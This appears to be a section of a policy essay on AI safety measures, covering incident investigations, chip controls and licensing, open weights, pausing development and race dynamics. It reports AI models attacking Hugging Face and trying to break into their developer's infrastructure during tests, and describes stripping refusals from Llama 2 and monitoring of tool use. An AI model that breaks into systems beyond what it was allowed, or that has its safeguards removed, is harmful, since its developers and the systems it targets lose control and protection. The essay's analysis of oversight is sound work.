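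Testing is probably still worth the risk if companies contain it properly. In August 2026 OpenAI had early evidence that Astra, a model it was developing, might be able to carry out cyberattacks at the most dangerous level on OpenAI's scale. OpenAI then required monitoring whenever Astra used tools. Without testing, a company would have had no reason to take this precaution. The Chernobyl accident also began during a safety test, and the sensible response was to test reactors more carefully.

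Testing a model's capabilities does not show how it will behave. In a later assessment of its own incidents, Anthropic admitted that its pre-release checks had given no warning of misbehaviour this serious. It has since added a test with a task that the model cannot solve by permitted means. This should help with the same fault, but the next incident may have a different cause.

Outside investigators also depend on the company they investigate. METR's team spent six days at OpenAI, which chose the period they could examine and could remove confidential information from their report. The team did not assess OpenAI's remedies, and had to rely on AI agents that were often unreliable to read much of the evidence. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. It acknowledged that it had made some decisions about wording and redactions partly to avoid discouraging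 companies from inviting investigators, but it stood by its conclusions.

METR wants companies to record such incidents and let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. American pilots' confidential reports of their own mistakes serve a similar purpose. A legal right of access would make investigators less dependent on a company's goodwill.

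### Licences and chip controls

Developers need many thousands of specialised chips to train the largest AI systems. A government that controls the chips can therefore limit who builds such systems without watching everyone. It can also require a licence before a company trains or releases one. If each developer has a 2 percent chance of releasing something disastrous in a given year, the chance that at least one does so is about 18 percent with ten developers and about 6 percent with three.

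But each of those three developers would have much more power than any of the ten. The three could also agree on prices or work closely with a government that wanted to watch its critics. If AI becomes as powerful as its developers expect, the officials who issue licences could decide who holds that power, and this could help a tyranny become permanent.

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The evidence suggests the restrictions slowed Chinese companies without stopping them. In January 2025 China's DeepSeek released a model that roughly matched OpenAI's best public reasoning model at the time. DeepSeek used chips that the American manufacturer Nvidia had weakened to comply with the original rules. Its founder had said in 2024 that the ban on advanced chips was a bigger problem for the company than money.

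Some chips also reach China illegally. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that smugglers brought in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand in 2024. Governments can change the rules for commercial reasons too. In December 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell China a more powerful chip in exchange for a quarter of the revenue.

Chip controls also encourage China to make its own chips. In 2024 the Chinese government set up a $47.5 billion fund for its chip industry. The American controls do not explain all of this spending, because China had wanted to make its own chips long before them, but they made it more urgent. Once China can make enough advanced chips, the United States will lose a way to slow Chinese developers and a way to keep track of them. Controls are therefore most useful for gaining time, and their value depends on how governments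 use that time.

Licensing could also burden small companies more than large ones. A rule that costs $5 million a year to follow would take 1 percent of revenue from a company with $500 million in annual revenue, but half from one with $10 million. California and New York have rules on advanced AI that apply only to developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue. Startups dispute that this threshold spares them, according to Lawfare, a website about law and national security.

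In the summer of 2026 the heads of three leading developers, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, published similar proposals for outside checks, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). In the same few weeks the American government twice restricted or delayed access to new models, so it was already using some of the power of a licensing authority. A law could at least define when officials may do this and let companies appeal.

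Companies may support rules that suit them, but good rules also need capable inspectors. A reviewer for the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objected that one blueprint for federal rules looks like a list of duties but is a sequence of steps with unstated prerequisites, and that its tests and audits cannot work until those prerequisites are in place. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* partly accepts this point and asks governments and industry to set standards for independent evaluators while the rules take effect.

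### Open release of model weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learns during training. Anyone who has them can run the model on their own computers and change it as they like. Supporters of releasing weights openly argue that it lets universities study AI and small companies build on it, and that no single company or government can then cut off people's access. Open release fits the aim of d/acc, Buterin's programme for defensive technology without central control.

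The countervailing risk is that users can remove the safeguards. In 2023 Simon Lermen and colleagues removed nearly all the refusals from Meta's Llama 2 chat models for less than $200 per model. Filters and monitors do not help either, because a company can run them only on its own servers. Anthropic said that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the behaviour in its three incidents, but an attacker who had the weights could leave those safeguards out.

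Open release is also irreversible. A company that finds a danger in a model on its own servers can fix or withdraw the model within hours, but nobody can recall every copy of the weights once thousands of people have downloaded them. This matters more if the worst likely misuse is causing a pandemic than if it is sending spam.

Evidence about the actual harm from open AI models is limited. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued that these models should be judged by their marginal risk, meaning the harm they make possible beyond what people could already do with a search engine or a closed model. They found that most studies of misuse had not made this comparison. The American government's telecommunications agency concluded the same year that there was too little evidence to justify restricting open models, and recommended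 that the government watch for new dangers.

Those conclusions were reasonable for the models of 2024, but we can infer little from them about much stronger ones. In August 2026, OpenAI expected other developers' models, including open ones, to soon match the abilities of its own models that had attacked Hugging Face. A company can add monitors to its closed model, but the users of an open model decide for themselves whether to add them.

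Developers can remove some of the danger before they release a model. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues removed texts about dangerous biology from the material they used to train a model. The model was no worse at unrelated tasks, and attempts to teach it the missing knowledge afterwards made little progress, even with 300 million tokens (words and parts of words) of relevant text. This applies Kletz's principle of inherently safer design to knowledge instead of chemicals. An important limitation is that the model could still use dangerous information supplied in a question. The method is also harder to apply to hacking, because attack and defence need much the same knowledge.

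Openly releasing a model's weights spreads power less than supporters hope, because running the largest models still requires expensive chips, and a company that publishes its weights today may keep the next model to itself. Open release is well justified when people could recover from the worst misuse, since the benefits are widely shared and outside researchers can find faults. If a model could help a small group kill millions, the net-risk rule probably favours keeping the weights closed, with some outside check on the company that holds them.

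### Pausing and slowing down

A developer can also stop or slow its work until its safeguards catch up, but a rival may overtake it in the meantime. Suppose a careful developer has a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if it is first to build a very powerful system, and a less careful rival has a 15 percent chance if it is first. Slowing down would reduce the careful developer's chance to 3 percent. The table assumes that the rival is equally careless in every case.

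| Who slows down | Chance that the rival is first | Total chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10% | 6.0% |
| The careful developer | 30% | 6.6% |
| Both | 10% | 4.2% |

Slowing down alone makes things worse in this example because it gives the rival too large an advantage. If the rival's chance of being first rose only to 20 percent, slowing alone would help a little, and at 25 percent it would make no difference. A developer with a long lead can therefore slow down by itself without making things worse, while one in a close race may need an agreement.

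Anthropic changed its policy for a similar reason. In 2023 it promised to pause if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. It rewrote the policy in February 2026, and Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The table shows why this can be rational. But the promise now lapses when the race is closest, which is when companies have the strongest reason to neglect safety.

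Companies paused some work that summer. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and had delayed its largest planned training run. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI paused training of its latest models again in September after further incidents. Anthropic stopped outside cyber tests of unreleased models and paused its riskier training tasks for several weeks. By the end of August it had resumed the tests and most of the training.

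These pauses show that leading companies can stop for a while without collapsing, but not that a company would stop for a year while its rivals carried on. Anthropic distinguishes between pacing inside one company, where managers put safety ahead of speed, and pacing across the field, which requires companies and governments to coordinate.

According to the think tank IFP, more than 1,300 people at leading AI companies signed a letter in July 2026 called "Pacing the Frontier", asking the American government to prepare to slow the automation of AI research through international agreements. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune (2026) that the signers he had spoken to did not want a pause, but that companies wanted to be able to slow down later with a third party's support.

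In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) and called on companies to slow down now. His reasons were that AI systems were doing more and more of the work of building their successors, and that the Hugging Face attack had shown what a group of disobedient agents could do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That forecast is his own judgement, and he did not show how he reached it.

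Amodei thought that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. Today's models can, so he expected that even one or two extra years would greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Independent experts work inside each company with much the same access as employees, and check whether it keeps its safety promises.
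- **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with help from governments where the law makes this difficult.
- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones and try to verify them.

Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, the one step a company can take alone. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, promised to do the same. Elon Musk, whose company xAI is a competitor, supported Amodei too. But Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he thought research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new abilities from the public. Withholding a release would protect the public from misuse, but it would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, which came mainly from a model that OpenAI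 had never released.

Governments were less enthusiastic. The commentator Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins". Chinese state media called the plan an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. They had some grounds for suspicion. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei also wants to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China.

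Chip controls could make a slowdown safer but an agreement harder to reach. They lower the chance that China overtakes a slower United States, the most important figure in the table. But China has less reason to accept limits that would leave it permanently behind. Negotiators could offer to relax the controls in return for inspections, though this would give up part of the lead that lets the United States slow down with less risk of being overtaken.

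Other critics question Anthropic's motives. Anthropic had already called for a slowdown in June, and Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) noted that the company had reportedly filed to go public only days earlier. A leading AI company also benefits if everyone slows down. None of this makes the argument wrong, but it is a good reason to have outsiders set the limits.

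In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, a follow-up essay from November, Amodei (2026) rejected a complete stop as neither feasible nor desirable. He proposed a law requiring risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators, a slower pace, and speed limits to prevent AI from improving itself without people. By then, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and the White House had published an accord recommending similar steps. The accord was voluntary, so any company could drop out if a rival pulled ahead.

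Delay also harms people who would benefit from AI. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. Suppose that AI would save a million lives a year through better medicine. A year's delay would then lead to a million deaths, but it would still save lives on average if it reduced the chance of human extinction by more than 1 in 8,000. Most people who worry about extinction from AI think a well-used year could reduce the risk by much more than that. People who consider extinction practically impossible will conclude from the same calculation that delay would lead to more deaths than it prevented.

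### How each safeguard affects the race

Alignment training and testing leave the competition between developers in place, and can put careful companies at a disadvantage. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitors. A rival that skips the monitoring can spend that power on a better model. This is a multipolar trap. A rule requiring all developers to monitor would remove the disadvantage.

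Tests can still influence the AI race, because evidence of danger changes what competitors expect to gain from rushing. The Hugging Face attack helped persuade Amodei that companies should slow down, and OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot".

Licensing affects competition more directly, because every company in a country has to meet the same standard, but it does not bind developers abroad. Chip controls change which country is ahead, but they do not make either country less eager to win, and they may make China more eager. Open release probably speeds up the race, because followers can start from the leader's work, but it also lowers the profit from being first.

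A pause by one company leaves its rivals' incentives unchanged, but coordinated slowing changes them if each side can check the others. It therefore comes closest of the five safeguards to treating the cause, though it is also the least developed. Embedded evaluators could do some of the checking, but no agreement yet limits how fast companies may develop AI. IFP recommends that the United States use its talks with China to prepare guidelines and ways to verify compliance.

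Amodei hopes that competition can also improve safety, in what he calls a "race to the top". He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. Altman's promise to accept evaluators is some evidence that companies copy one another's good practices. Anthropic's retreat from its pause commitment suggests that such competition works better for practices that require little sacrifice.

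### Protection from systems that already exist

Even a perfect agreement to slow down would come too late for some dangers. Companies have already released models that people can misuse, and nobody can recall the open ones. Criminals could keep using today's models even if every laboratory stopped training tomorrow, and would probably find better ways to use them. Agreements also take years to negotiate, and Amodei's warning concerned the next 6 to 12 months.

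Downstream measures can help immediately. OpenAI repeated the kind of test that had gone wrong, this time with the instructions and software that surround its public chatbot, and the models tried to break into the company's infrastructure less than a hundredth as often. OpenAI already had these protections but had not applied them to the original tests.

Such protections work only where somebody applies them, so potential targets also need their own defences. In the Anthropic incidents, the models got in through ordinary weaknesses that the owners could have fixed. Fixing them would also protect against human criminals, and would be useful whether or not the race slows down.
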